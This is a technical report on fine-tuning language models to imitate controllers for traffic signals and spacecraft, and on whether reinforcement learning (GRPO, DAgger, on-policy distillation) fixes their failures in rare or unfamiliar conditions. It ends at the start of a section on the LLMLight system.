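# Language models trained to imitate controllers, and whether reinforcement learning repairs their failures on varied tasks

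## How a language model becomes a controller

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word, or a piece of a longer one) given the text so far. Companies train such models to write prose and code. A model that can write "north-south green" can also control a traffic light if one program turns the sensor readings into text and another turns the model's reply into a command. Researchers have tried using language models to control traffic signals, data centres, insulin doses, spacecraft, games and robots.

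A language model is usually turned into a controller in two stages. *Imitation fine-tuning* continues the model's training on the recorded decisions of a *teacher*, which may be a human expert, a hand-written rule, a numerical optimiser or a larger language model. *Refinement* then has the model make its own decisions and trains it on scores for the results. Researchers add refinement because models trained only by imitation tend to do well in conditions like those in the record and badly in unusual ones. It is hard to tell whether refinement fixes this, because systems that use it usually differ from the systems they are compared with in several other ways.

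### A traffic light as a decision problem

At a junction where four roads meet, a traffic signal controller picks every 30 seconds which movements get the next green: through traffic from east and west, left turns from east and west, or the same two for north and south. *LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) simulates junctions of this kind, with three seconds of yellow and two of all-red after each green.

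The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where each driver is heading. A real controller observes only part of it, here the number of cars waiting and approaching in each lane. Many papers loosely call that part the state too. The *action* is the phase that turns green. The *reward* is a numerical score for the result, such as minus the number of cars left waiting. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the controller observes to an action.

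The *horizon* is how far ahead the results count. An hour of simulated traffic holds about a hundred decisions, and a phase that empties one queue now may flood the next junction two minutes later. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter, gives the standard way to add up such delayed effects:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a queue ten decisions from now counts for about a third as much as the same queue today.

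### Numbers in, a command out

At one moment in a simulation by Lai and colleagues, the junction looks like this:

| Phase | Cars waiting | Cars approaching |
|---|---|---|
| East-west, through | 5 | 5 |
| East-west, left turns | 0 | 1 |
| North-south, through | 2 | 7 |
| North-south, left turns | 7 | 3 |

The prompt describes the junction, then lists these counts line by line. It ends with instructions to reason step by step and then put the code of one phase between "signal" tags. A program searches the reply for the tags and passes the phase to the simulator.

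The prompt also includes the advice that long queues matter most and distant cars are not urgent. This is a traffic engineer's rule of thumb, and any model that can follow it will pick the north-south left turns here without fine-tuning. ChatGPT-3.5, given these counts, instead reasoned that the emptiest lanes should go first and chose the east-west left turns, where nobody was waiting. Part of a controller's skill may therefore come from its prompt, so a fair comparison has to use the same prompt throughout.

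Continuous quantities need more care. *Autonomous Reasoning for Spacecraft Control* (Jain and Linares, 2026) uses a language model to stop a tumbling spacecraft. The prompt gives the spin rate about each axis in radians per second, the spacecraft's inertia, the limits on spin and torque, and the five seconds available. The reply must contain an explanation followed by ten torque vectors, with each number given to three decimal places. A parser extracts the numbers with regular expressions (search patterns for text), checks that there are ten vectors, and clips any torque beyond the limit. If it finds no usable numbers, the spacecraft gets a safe default command or, during training, the model gets a penalty. The model and the parser therefore control the spacecraft together, and clipping can hide the model's error when it outputs too large a torque.

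The advantage of text over a fixed list of inputs and outputs is that the prompt can describe the available actions afresh each time. *Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (2025) introduces REG-TSC, a system whose prompt states the shape of the junction and lists its available signal phases, so one model can take junctions with different layouts as input.

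A language model can produce the decisions without a new network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a language model "already is a policy", because its next-token probabilities define what it will do in any textual situation. However, the word "action" can refer to different things. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), like much work on language models, treats each *token* as an action, so the "next state" is the old text plus one token. A model controlling a traffic light may generate a couple of hundred tokens before a phase changes and any car moves. In this report, "action" always means the command that reaches the junction or the spacecraft.

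### Copying the teacher

Imitation fine-tuning needs a set of demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt $X$ and the teacher's reply $Y$. Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{w=1}^{|Y|} \log P_\theta(y_w \mid X, y_{<w})$$

The term $P_\theta(y_w \mid X, y_{<w})$ is the probability the model gives to the teacher's $w$-th token, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. If the model gives every token in the reply a probability near 1, the loss is near zero.

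When the teacher's reply includes reasoning, the loss sums over the tokens of both the reasoning and the action, and the reasoning is much longer. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens, one of which names the phase. If a model gives the phase a probability of 0.5 and each of the other 199 tokens a probability of 0.9, its loss is about 21.7, of which the phase contributes 0.7. A model can therefore look well trained by this measure and still choose the teacher's phase only half the time. The problem is usually smaller in practice, because the phase tends to follow from the sentence before it, so the model really makes the decision slightly earlier, in the tokens that compare the queues.

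The written reasoning also may not reflect how the teacher reached its decision. Jain and Linares computed their torques with numerical solvers and had a program write an explanation for each starting state. A model can learn to reproduce such explanations without learning to solve the problem itself.

The loss also doesn't measure the consequences of a wrong phase. If the model gives the teacher's phase the same probability in two cases, the loss is the same in both, even if the wrong phase would delay two cars in one case and block the whole road in the other.

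The traffic and spacecraft systems both save memory by using *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (*LoRA*, 2021). It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two much thinner matrices. The layer then computes with $W_0 + BA$. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

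### Training on the model's own decisions

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, gives one formula that covers imitation and most kinds of refinement. Slightly simplified, the direction in which training moves the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t} c \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

where $q$ is a prompt, $o$ an output, $D$ the source of the outputs, $\pi_\theta$ the model, and $c$ a weight. In imitation, the outputs come from the teacher and $c$ is always 1. In refinement, the outputs come from the model itself and $c$ depends on how well they did; it can be negative, in which case the output becomes less likely.

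Both changes seem to matter, at least in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* compared training on correct answers from the current model (*on-policy* training) with training on correct answers the imitation-only model had produced at the start. The two methods did about equally well early on, but on-policy training did better later. Using graded weights that also make poor answers less likely improved results further.

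The controllers in the later cases get their weights in three ways.

**Ranking by a critic.** A *critic* is a separate model that estimates the future reward of an action. Lai and colleagues sample four replies to the same prompt, have a critic score the phase each one chose, and train the model to give the better-scoring replies higher probability. If $q_i$ is the critic's score for reply $i$ and $p_i$ the average log-probability of its tokens, the core of the loss is

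$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{q_i > q_j} e^{\,p_j - p_i}\Big)$$

with a further term to guard against the model getting worse overall. Only the order of the scores counts. If all four replies choose the same phase, there are no pairs to rank, the sum is empty, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. And since the critic stands in for the real outcome, its errors can pass into the policy.

**Weighting by reward.** The REG-TSC paper keeps the imitation loss almost as it is, but applies it to the model's own replies and multiplies each reply's term by the reward it earned:

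$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(X,Y,r)} r \sum_{w} \log P_\theta(y_w \mid X, y_{<w})$$

This loss is simple, but its individual updates are noisy. If one phase earns a reward of 5 and another earns 4, the loss raises the probability of both. With enough fresh samples, the larger increase for the better phase outweighs the other, so the updates move in the right direction on average.

**Policy gradients.** These methods replace the raw reward with an *advantage*, which measures how much better an output did than some baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, estimates the baseline with a second learned model and clips the objective so that one batch of data gives little incentive to move any action's probability by more than, say, 20 per cent. For a language model, that second model is typically about as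 large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's average as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

It keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the imitation-only one at first.

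Suppose the model writes four replies to one traffic prompt, and a reply earns 1 if the signal phase it chooses shortens the queues and 0 if not. If only the first reply succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25, and subtracting it from each reward gives advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The update makes every token of the successful reply more likely and every token of the other three less likely, so it also reinforces any poor reasoning that came before a lucky choice.

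Those figures leave out the division by the standard deviation, as Jain and Linares do for their spacecraft. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.43 here, gives 1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argued for dropping the division because it gives extra weight to prompts on which the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Extra weight on hard prompts may be useful, though, for a controller that must handle rare problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) tested both versions on 6,000 simulated prompts. The version with the division improved on the hardest prompts, while the other stalled. This is weak evidence, because the simulation used a toy model with no language.

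Neither version learns anything from a group in which every reply earns the same reward. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick give the chance of such a group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's success rate and $G$ is the group size. With four replies, the chance is 12.5 per cent at a success rate of one half and 81 per cent at a success rate of 5 per cent, so most groups teach the model nothing in the situations it handles worst. Control rewards usually take more than two values, which makes accidental ties less common, but four replies that name the same phase still earn the same reward in a deterministic simulator.

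GRPO also needs to try several actions from the same starting point, which is possible in a simulator that can be reset but not on a real street. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that repeated attempts from one starting point are much less natural for robots than for text.

### What counts as an unfamiliar condition

Papers on these controllers often claim that they "generalise", and the word covers at least three different things.

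The mildest change is in intensity, where the junction and its four phases stay the same but traffic is heavier or lighter. Lai and colleagues test their controller on roughly four times the usual traffic and describe such conditions as "out-of-distribution". In a sense they are, but the longest-queue rule still applies when the queues are longer.

Imitating the teacher can fail in rare events. For example, ordinary traffic records contain few cases of clearing the way for an ambulance approaching a red light. The right response may be to keep the longest queue waiting, in which case the teacher's usual habit of serving that queue first would be a mistake.

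The structure of the task can also differ, as when a junction has three arms or a different number of phases, or a card game has altered rules. Such conditions are *heterogeneous*. The controller has to apply what it learned to actions that may not have existed in training.

Success with one of these is little evidence of success with the others, and a single test can easily mix them. The REG-TSC paper, for example, trains on a network of 19 junctions in Hangzhou and tests on "extreme" traffic in a network of 177 junctions in Beijing. The total flow is about four times as high but spreads over nine times as many junctions, so the test doesn't measure the effect of heavier traffic alone.

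To measure what refinement contributes, the refined model should be compared with an *imitation-only model*, which has the same base model, prompt and demonstrations but skips the second stage. Both should be tested in conditions that appeared in neither stage of training. If the refinement stage included three-armed junctions and the demonstrations did not, the refined model may do better at them only because it was trained on them. A comparison with only another kind of controller, such as a small network trained from scratch, does not isolate the effect of refinement, because the imitation-only model might have beaten that controller too.

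## Why a copied controller fails on rare conditions, and what a second stage can change

A model can match nearly all of a teacher's decisions and still control traffic badly. For example, a company might train a traffic light controller by imitation alone, with 95 per cent of the demonstrations coming from four-way junctions and 5 per cent from junctions of other shapes.

### A low average can hide a high error rate

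After training, the copy picks a different phase from the teacher in 1 per cent of decisions at four-way junctions and in 10 per cent at the others. The company tests it on demonstrations that it kept out of training, which have the same mix of shapes. The measured error is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 1.45\%$$

The company then installs the controller in a city where half the junctions have other shapes, and the error becomes

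$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 5.5\%$$

The error rate is almost four times as high, even though the model is the same. A difference like this between the situations in training and those in which the policy acts is called a *covariate shift*.

The same averaging affects training. Halving the error at four-way junctions would lower the measured error by 0.475 percentage points, almost as much as the 0.5 points from getting every decision right at all the other shapes. Language models minimise log loss rather than the error rate, but log loss is averaged over the same lopsided mix.

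The company could fix these problems without reinforcement learning, by reporting the error for each shape separately and collecting more demonstrations of the unusual ones.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The situations a controller meets depend on its own decisions as well as on the city, because a badly timed green light changes the queues it faces 30 seconds later. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that ordinary supervised learning ignores this effect, since it assumes that test cases arrive independently of the model's answers.

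Suppose a copied controller makes 120 decisions in an hour at one four-way junction in the invented city, with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each. If the demonstrations also cover the sort of queue that follows a mistake, the error rate stays at 1 per cent, and the expected number of bad decisions is 120 × 0.01 = 1.2.

Now suppose that the first mistake jams the junction. The teacher never caused a jam, so no demonstration shows how to clear one, and in the worst case every later decision is wrong as well. Decision number $t$ is then good only if the copy has made no mistake up to and including that point, which has probability $0.99^t$. Adding up the chances of a bad decision gives

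$$\sum_{t=1}^{120}\left(1-0.99^t\right) = 120 - \frac{0.99\,(1-0.99^{120})}{0.01} \approx 120 - 69.4 = 50.6$$

Both copies have the same error rate on the teacher's situations, so the company's test cannot tell them apart. The same sum for the other shapes, with their 10 per cent error rate, shows how the two problems combine:

| Junction | Error per decision | Bad decisions per hour, copy recovers | Bad decisions per hour, copy never recovers |
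|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way | 1% | 1.2 | 50.6 |
| Other shapes | 10% | 12 | 111 |

Real junctions fall somewhere between the last two columns, since most jams clear eventually.

Ross and Bagnell proved a general limit on the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

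where $J$ is the expected total cost of a policy, $\hat\pi$ the copy, $\pi^*$ the teacher, $T$ the number of decisions and $\epsilon$ the copy's error rate in the teacher's situations. Each decision costs between 0 and 1. For the invented junction the bound is 144, which says nothing, because there are only 120 decisions to get wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) accordingly writes the extra cost as the smaller of $T$ and $T^2\epsilon$.

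Quadratic growth matters more when errors are rare. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a copy that never recovers makes about 7 bad decisions in one hour and about 27 in two. Doubling the time nearly quadruples the number of bad decisions because the copy has twice as many chances to make its first mistake and, on average, about twice as much time left after it.

### Asking the teacher about the copy's own situations

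If the trouble is that the teacher never visited the copy's situations, one remedy is to go there and ask. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), does this in rounds:

1. Train a copy on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the copy control the system, perhaps with the teacher taking some of the decisions early on, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of them.
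4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new copy on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the researchers keep whichever copy does best in validation.

The guarantee replaces $T^2\epsilon$ with roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations that the copies themselves reached, and $u$ is the most bad decisions that one mistake can add if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Suppose a jam in the invented city adds five bad decisions when the teacher takes over to clear it. With $u = 5$ and a 1 per cent error rate, the main term of the bound is 5 × 120 × 0.01 = 6 bad decisions an hour, against 50.6 for the copy that never recovers. If even the teacher cannot clear a jam, $u$ can be as large as the number of decisions left in the hour, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

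Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human as the teacher, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the teacher. DAgger beat earlier imitation methods on both. However, the number of rounds needed in theory grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, and the teacher has to be available in every round. The teacher can therefore be a hand-written rule or a numerical solver, but not a log of a human operator's past decisions.

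DAgger trains a controller on the situations the controller itself reaches, but uses no rewards. If a controller refined with reinforcement learning beats an imitation-only one, some of the gain may come just from training on such situations. Adding DAgger to the comparison would show how much.

### The dispute over long horizons

For more than a decade the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that it is too pessimistic for the way people actually train these models. The older analysis counts wrong actions one at a time. Language models and many other copies minimise the log loss, and for that loss Foster, Block and Misra proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

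$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is total reward instead of cost, $n$ is the number of complete runs the teacher demonstrated, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies training could produce. The horizon $T$ does not appear, but if every decision can earn up to 1, then $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

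The proof compares whole runs. If the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, the copy's run and the teacher's run are identical until they first disagree. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same in the teacher's situations as in the copy's, so covariate shift does not affect the calculation. The copy can lose at most $R$ in a run that contains a disagreement, and minimizing the log loss keeps the probability of such runs low.

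This is consistent with the calculation above. A copy with a fixed 1 per cent error rate still makes at least one error in 70 per cent of hours, and if it never recovers, it still makes 50.6 bad decisions on average. Foster, Block and Misra showed that more demonstrations lower the 70 per cent figure, at a pace that need not slow as the runs get longer.

The result assumes that the model can represent the teacher's policy exactly, that it uses the same weights at every step, and that the teacher is deterministic. Language models meet the second condition; without it, the number of possible policies would grow with the horizon. If the teacher sometimes acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon, and DAgger does not avoid this in general. Even with a deterministic teacher, no method that queries the teacher can improve on the bound for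 every problem. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had already reached a similar conclusion about the worst case.

Foster and colleagues found that copies did about as well relative to the teacher over long runs as over short ones in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Each copy had the same network design as its teacher, so the first condition held by construction. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the copies did worse on longer strings. Their explanation is that longer strings need a more complex teacher.

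Language-model controllers probably break that first condition most often. The teacher may be a much larger model, a solver working at full numerical precision, or a program that can see neighbouring junctions when the copy cannot. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when no available model matches the teacher exactly. It measures the gap between the copy's runs and the teacher's with the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two have identical probabilities. If the best available model has a gap of $\epsilon^2$, training on the log loss can produce a model whose gap is about $\epsilon^2 T$ over $T$ decisions. A best possible gap of 0.001 could thus become about 0.12 over 120 decisions. The paper also proves that every method that adds up a separate loss for each step faces a barrier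 of this kind, including methods that query the teacher online, such as DAgger.

Copying can fail even more severely when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the error of a smooth, deterministic copy can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the system settles by itself after a disturbance and the teacher's actions vary smoothly. The proof uses two systems, each with a teacher that steadies that system but not the other. The demonstrations contain too little information to tell which system the copy is in, so whatever the copy learns, it destabilises one of them.

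Simchowitz and colleagues also found that copying works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the teacher's usual path, and in their simulations it helped to commit to several actions at a time. Jain and Linares's spacecraft model commits to ten torques in each reply. It also writes them as digits, and for discrete tokens the error grows at most polynomially. But that result relies on the copy matching the teacher's action exactly, which is hard when the action is a number with three decimal places. It is unclear which result better describes such a model.

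In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) fine-tuned a language model on runs labelled with optimal or near-optimal actions. On long decision problems, its gap from optimal performance was roughly half that of the untuned model given a few examples in its prompt. They also prove a theorem, but it is about a much simpler network and assumes that the network's errors stay under control in the situations its own policy reaches. That assumption rules out harmful covariate shift, so the theorem is no evidence that language models avoid it.

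All these results come from long runs under the same range of conditions that the teacher demonstrated, so they are weak evidence that a copy can handle rare conditions. Suppose that a copy strays from the teacher in only 2 per cent of runs, and that unusual junctions make up 5 per cent of runs. If all the straying happened at unusual junctions, which is possible, the copy would fail at 40 per cent of them. A city with more such junctions would reveal these failures even in short runs.

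### Copying the teacher's gaps

Each imitation bound compares the copy with its teacher. Foster and colleagues state explicitly that the teacher can be any policy, even a bad one.

Suppose the invented company's teacher always serves the longest queue and so leaves ambulances waiting at red lights. A perfect copy has an error rate of zero when measured against the teacher, at every junction shape and over any horizon, but it leaves ambulances waiting just as often. More demonstrations will only make a copy repeat this mistake more consistently. DAgger won't correct it either, because its labels come from the same teacher.

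Student models sometimes outperform their teachers. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), the teacher scored 20.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and students of the same design and size scored higher after learning from it. But the training target does not reward such gains, and they are not a reliable way to improve how a controller handles ambulances.

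### What refinement changes

Refinement can address all of these problems because it can change which situations the model trains on, what it optimises, and how it uses failures.

A model that controls a simulated junction during training will sometimes jam it and then get practice at clearing jams. It gets this practice only if the prompts come from its own runs. If a researcher instead takes prompts from the teacher's record, samples several of the model's replies to each, and scores them, the model gets no such practice, because those prompts contain no jams. Papers describe both arrangements as training on the model's own outputs, but only the first deals with compounding mistakes.

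Changing the objective matters most when the model cannot copy everything, because a reward based on delay, unlike the imitation loss, gives the most weight to the mistakes that cause the most delay. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step problem to show how large the benefit can be. The teacher's behaviour at the first step is very complicated, but a simple correction at the second step makes up for any mistake. A model that imitates recorded runs has to learn the complicated step, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the complexity. A learner that can act and ask the teacher for corrections ignores the first step, learns the correction at the second, and needs only a handful of runs. In a variant of the problem, even corrections are not enough, and the learner has to find out the value of each action. Knowing those values helps only if the learner can also act for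 itself. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived, but a traffic model that imitates a controller with needlessly complicated behaviour may be in a similar position.

The remaining difference between imitation and refinement is how they handle failures. Demonstrations record what the teacher did, but they don't include bad decisions labelled as bad. Imitation makes other actions less likely only because probabilities must sum to 1, and this effect may be weak in situations unlike any in the record. Refinement with negative weights can sample an action that jams the junction and directly lower its probability. Unlike imitation, it can also reveal that the teacher's preferred action is a bad one.

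### Most practice goes to common conditions

Refinement can only reward replies that the model produces, so it inherits a weakness from the model it starts with. Suppose the invented company now refines its controller with GRPO, using groups of eight replies that each score 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one. Ambulances appear in 5 per cent of the prompts. The imitation-only model handles them well 1 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for ordinary traffic.

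Only groups with mixed results teach the model anything. For an ambulance prompt, the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%$$

and the chance that all eight do is negligible. Since only 5 per cent of prompts have ambulances, about 0.4 per cent of all groups teach the model anything about them. For ordinary traffic, the chance of a mixed group is $1 - 0.9^8 - 0.1^8$, or about 57 per cent, which comes to 54 per cent of all groups.

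So out of 1,000 groups, about 540 can teach the model something about ordinary traffic and about 4 can teach it something about ambulances. That is a ratio of about 140 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 in the original prompts. Refinement has made the imbalance in the data worse, even though the model has far more to learn about ambulances.

Larger groups would help, but at a 1 per cent success rate it takes 69 replies per prompt to have an even chance of at least one success. Some systems, such as REG-TSC, sample weak conditions more often during refinement. Adding a few good demonstrations of ambulances before refinement may take less work than either. If they raised the success rate from 1 to 10 per cent, 57 per cent of ambulance groups would be useful, or 2.8 per cent of all groups, seven times as many as before. A graded reward also helps, because eight bad replies may differ in how long they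 delay the ambulance.

### Why rewards can beat imitation at all

Refinement is puzzling when the reward itself comes from recorded data. Language-model companies often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score new answers in reinforcement learning. The reward model cannot contain more information than the choices it learned from, and sampling more answers adds no new human opinions, so training the policy directly on the choices ought to work just as well.

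Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, training a policy directly and training it through a reward model produce the same policy. The reward models and the policies must be able to express the same set of preferences, and training must find the best solution each time.

The two methods gave different results in an experiment on summarising online posts. The direct method raised the probability of the summary that people preferred relative to the one they rejected. The indirect method trained a reward model on the same pairs, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and used the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new pair. Both methods used the same training algorithm, starting model and number of steps. The indirect method won more often, and its lead stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage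 points as the amount of data varied.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that more samples made the search easier. The reward model's advantage remained when all the data came from a single model, which suggests that it did not come from being able to use more varied data.

The explanation that survived is a *generation-verification gap*. For many tasks, recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, so a reward model needs less data to learn than a policy does. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that do well under some fairly simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible policies. Consistent with this, a much smaller reward model chose between summaries almost as well as a large one. The advantage of the indirect method also almost disappeared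 in two tests designed to close the gap. When summaries were only two words long, producing one was about as easy as judging one, and the indirect method led by about one point at most. When summaries were scored by their overlap with a human-written reference, a judge would have had to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could write it out. The indirect method gave no improvement in that test.

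This is only indirect evidence about controllers, because the weaker method in these experiments learned from preferences rather than a teacher's demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues argue that similar reasoning applies to imitation. Control also looks like a task with a wide gap between checking a result and producing a good one, since counting the cars still waiting after ten minutes is much easier than choosing twenty phases in a row to keep that number low. Their theory predicts a larger advantage for reinforcement learning when a task needs more planning ahead, though they did not test this. It would predict a smaller advantage for a controller whose reward covers only the immediate effect of a single decision.

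Training a controller in a simulator also has an advantage that can be explained without such a theory. The simulator can compute what would have happened after an action the teacher never took, which no method could learn from the demonstrations. When a critic trained on recorded data replaces the simulator, any improvement again needs a theory to explain it.

### Reweighting what the model can already do

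How far can refinement take a model beyond its starting point? Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, argue that GRPO only reweights answers that the model could already give. Their argument starts from the objective, which is to earn as much reward as possible minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For rewards of 0 or 1, the best possible policy multiplies the probability of every correct reply by the same factor $a$ and then rescales, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model succeeds with probability $Q$, the refined one succeeds with probability

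$$\frac{aQ}{(1-Q)+aQ}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With a factor of 10, chosen only for illustration, the formula gives:

| Success before refinement | Success after refinement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 8.2 |
| 25% | 76.9% | 51.9 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 8.9 |

Reinforcement learning helps most when the imitation-only model succeeds sometimes but still has room to improve, and it adds nothing when the model never succeeds. Some of the web-task experiments measured how much room the imitation-only model left.

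For conditions that are merely difficult, the limit is looser than the formula makes it look, because the factor grows very quickly as the penalty weakens. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000, and a model that starts at 1 per cent could in principle reach 99.6 per cent. In practice, a shortage of useful groups is more likely to hold such a model back. The formula ignores this shortage because it describes the result of a perfect training run, not how long it takes to reach it.

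Ni and colleagues tested the idea on small models, which they trained from scratch so they knew exactly what each had seen. The tasks were puzzles with short strings of characters, such as replacing each character according to a fixed table or rotating the string by one place. Models that had seen only one-step and two-step puzzles in their initial training never solved a three-step puzzle, even after GRPO. When three-step puzzles made up between 2.5 and 33.3 per cent of the initial training, GRPO raised the success rate by 8 to 39 percentage points. Models also failed completely at combining two operations they had seen only separately, until their initial training included some combinations.

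In one partial exception, models that had seen only two-step and three-step puzzles could not solve one-step puzzles at first, but practising them with GRPO raised the success rate to about 6 per cent. Every longer puzzle includes single steps, so these models already had the component skills. If the same holds for controllers, a model trained on four-way junctions may adapt more easily to three-way junctions than to five-way ones.

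These models had about 45 million weights and were trained only on puzzles. An ordinary language model's training text covers traffic, ambulances and roundabouts, so the model will seldom start with a probability of exactly zero for an action. If the prompt lists four phases, the model probably gives each at least a small probability.

The limit also applies to single replies, and a controller makes many in a row. If a model gives the right phase a probability of 10 per cent at each of ten consecutive decisions, it will produce the whole correct sequence about once in ten billion attempts. If each decision has its own reward, refinement can raise the ten probabilities separately and reach a sequence that the model would practically never have sampled as a whole. If the only reward comes at the end of the run, the model must first produce the whole sequence by chance.

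### Letting a teacher grade the model's own output

*On-policy distillation* avoids the wait for a success. The model, or student, writes its own reply, and a stronger language model grades every token of it. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, describes it as combining the relevance of reinforcement learning with the detailed feedback of imitation. A reward at the end of a reply shows that something went wrong without showing where. A common version makes this quantity small:

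$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. The sum is large when the student writes tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. In the invented company's case, all 50 ambulance prompts out of 1,000 would produce feedback, where GRPO would get some from about 4.

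The method is closely related to DAgger, as *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) points out, and it too needs a teacher that knows what to do in situations it would not have got into itself. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a simple navigation task on a flat surface, in which the teacher and the student had learned to head for different targets. When the two directions were 30 or 45 degrees apart, the student learned to follow the teacher. At 60 degrees or more, the later parts of the student's path were more likely to enter regions where the teacher's feedback was mostly noise. If the method judged each early step by the feedback on all later steps, this noise affected the early steps too.

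*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared several teachers, and the most capable one failed to improve the student. Teachers were more likely to help if their token scores separated the student's correct replies from its incorrect ones. A company can check this before training by having the teacher score a few hundred of the student's replies.

*DTDD* (2026) proposes that when the student strays too far, the teacher take over partway through the reply and write a recovery, which the student then imitates. This tends to help only if the teacher can recover from that point and the student can learn the recovery.

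Sampling fresh outputs from the current model helped in *DeepSeekMath*, but it may matter less when a teacher grades the tokens. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* reports that in this case, replies sampled once from the student before training are often the better choice. Old samples may work less well for controllers than for text, because a policy that has stopped causing one kind of jam may start causing another that the samples do not include.

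Many teachers in control are not language models. A numerical solver can compute the torque it would apply, but it cannot grade the student's sentence about inertia, so it can supply DAgger-style corrections but not grades for every token. Where the teacher's own policy is wrong, as with the ambulance, its grades will be wrong too. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) notes that versions which add rewards to the teacher's grades can let a student surpass its teacher. For the ambulance, someone still has to write a reward that counts the delay.

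## Traffic lights at identical junctions: LLMLight

Lai and colleagues applied the two-stage method to traffic signals. They first posted LLMLight in December 2023 and published it in 2025 at KDD, a data-mining conference. LLMLight is the whole controller, including the prompt and the parser, and LightGPT is the language model they trained for it. Their main version of LightGPT starts from Llama2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, and the teacher is the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Both models are several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it includes a model trained only by imitation.

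All the junctions have four arms and the same four signal phases. The road networks used for training are a district of Jinan with 12 junctions and a district of Hangzhou with 16. Each simulation runs for an hour with recorded traffic.

### Filtering the teacher's decisions

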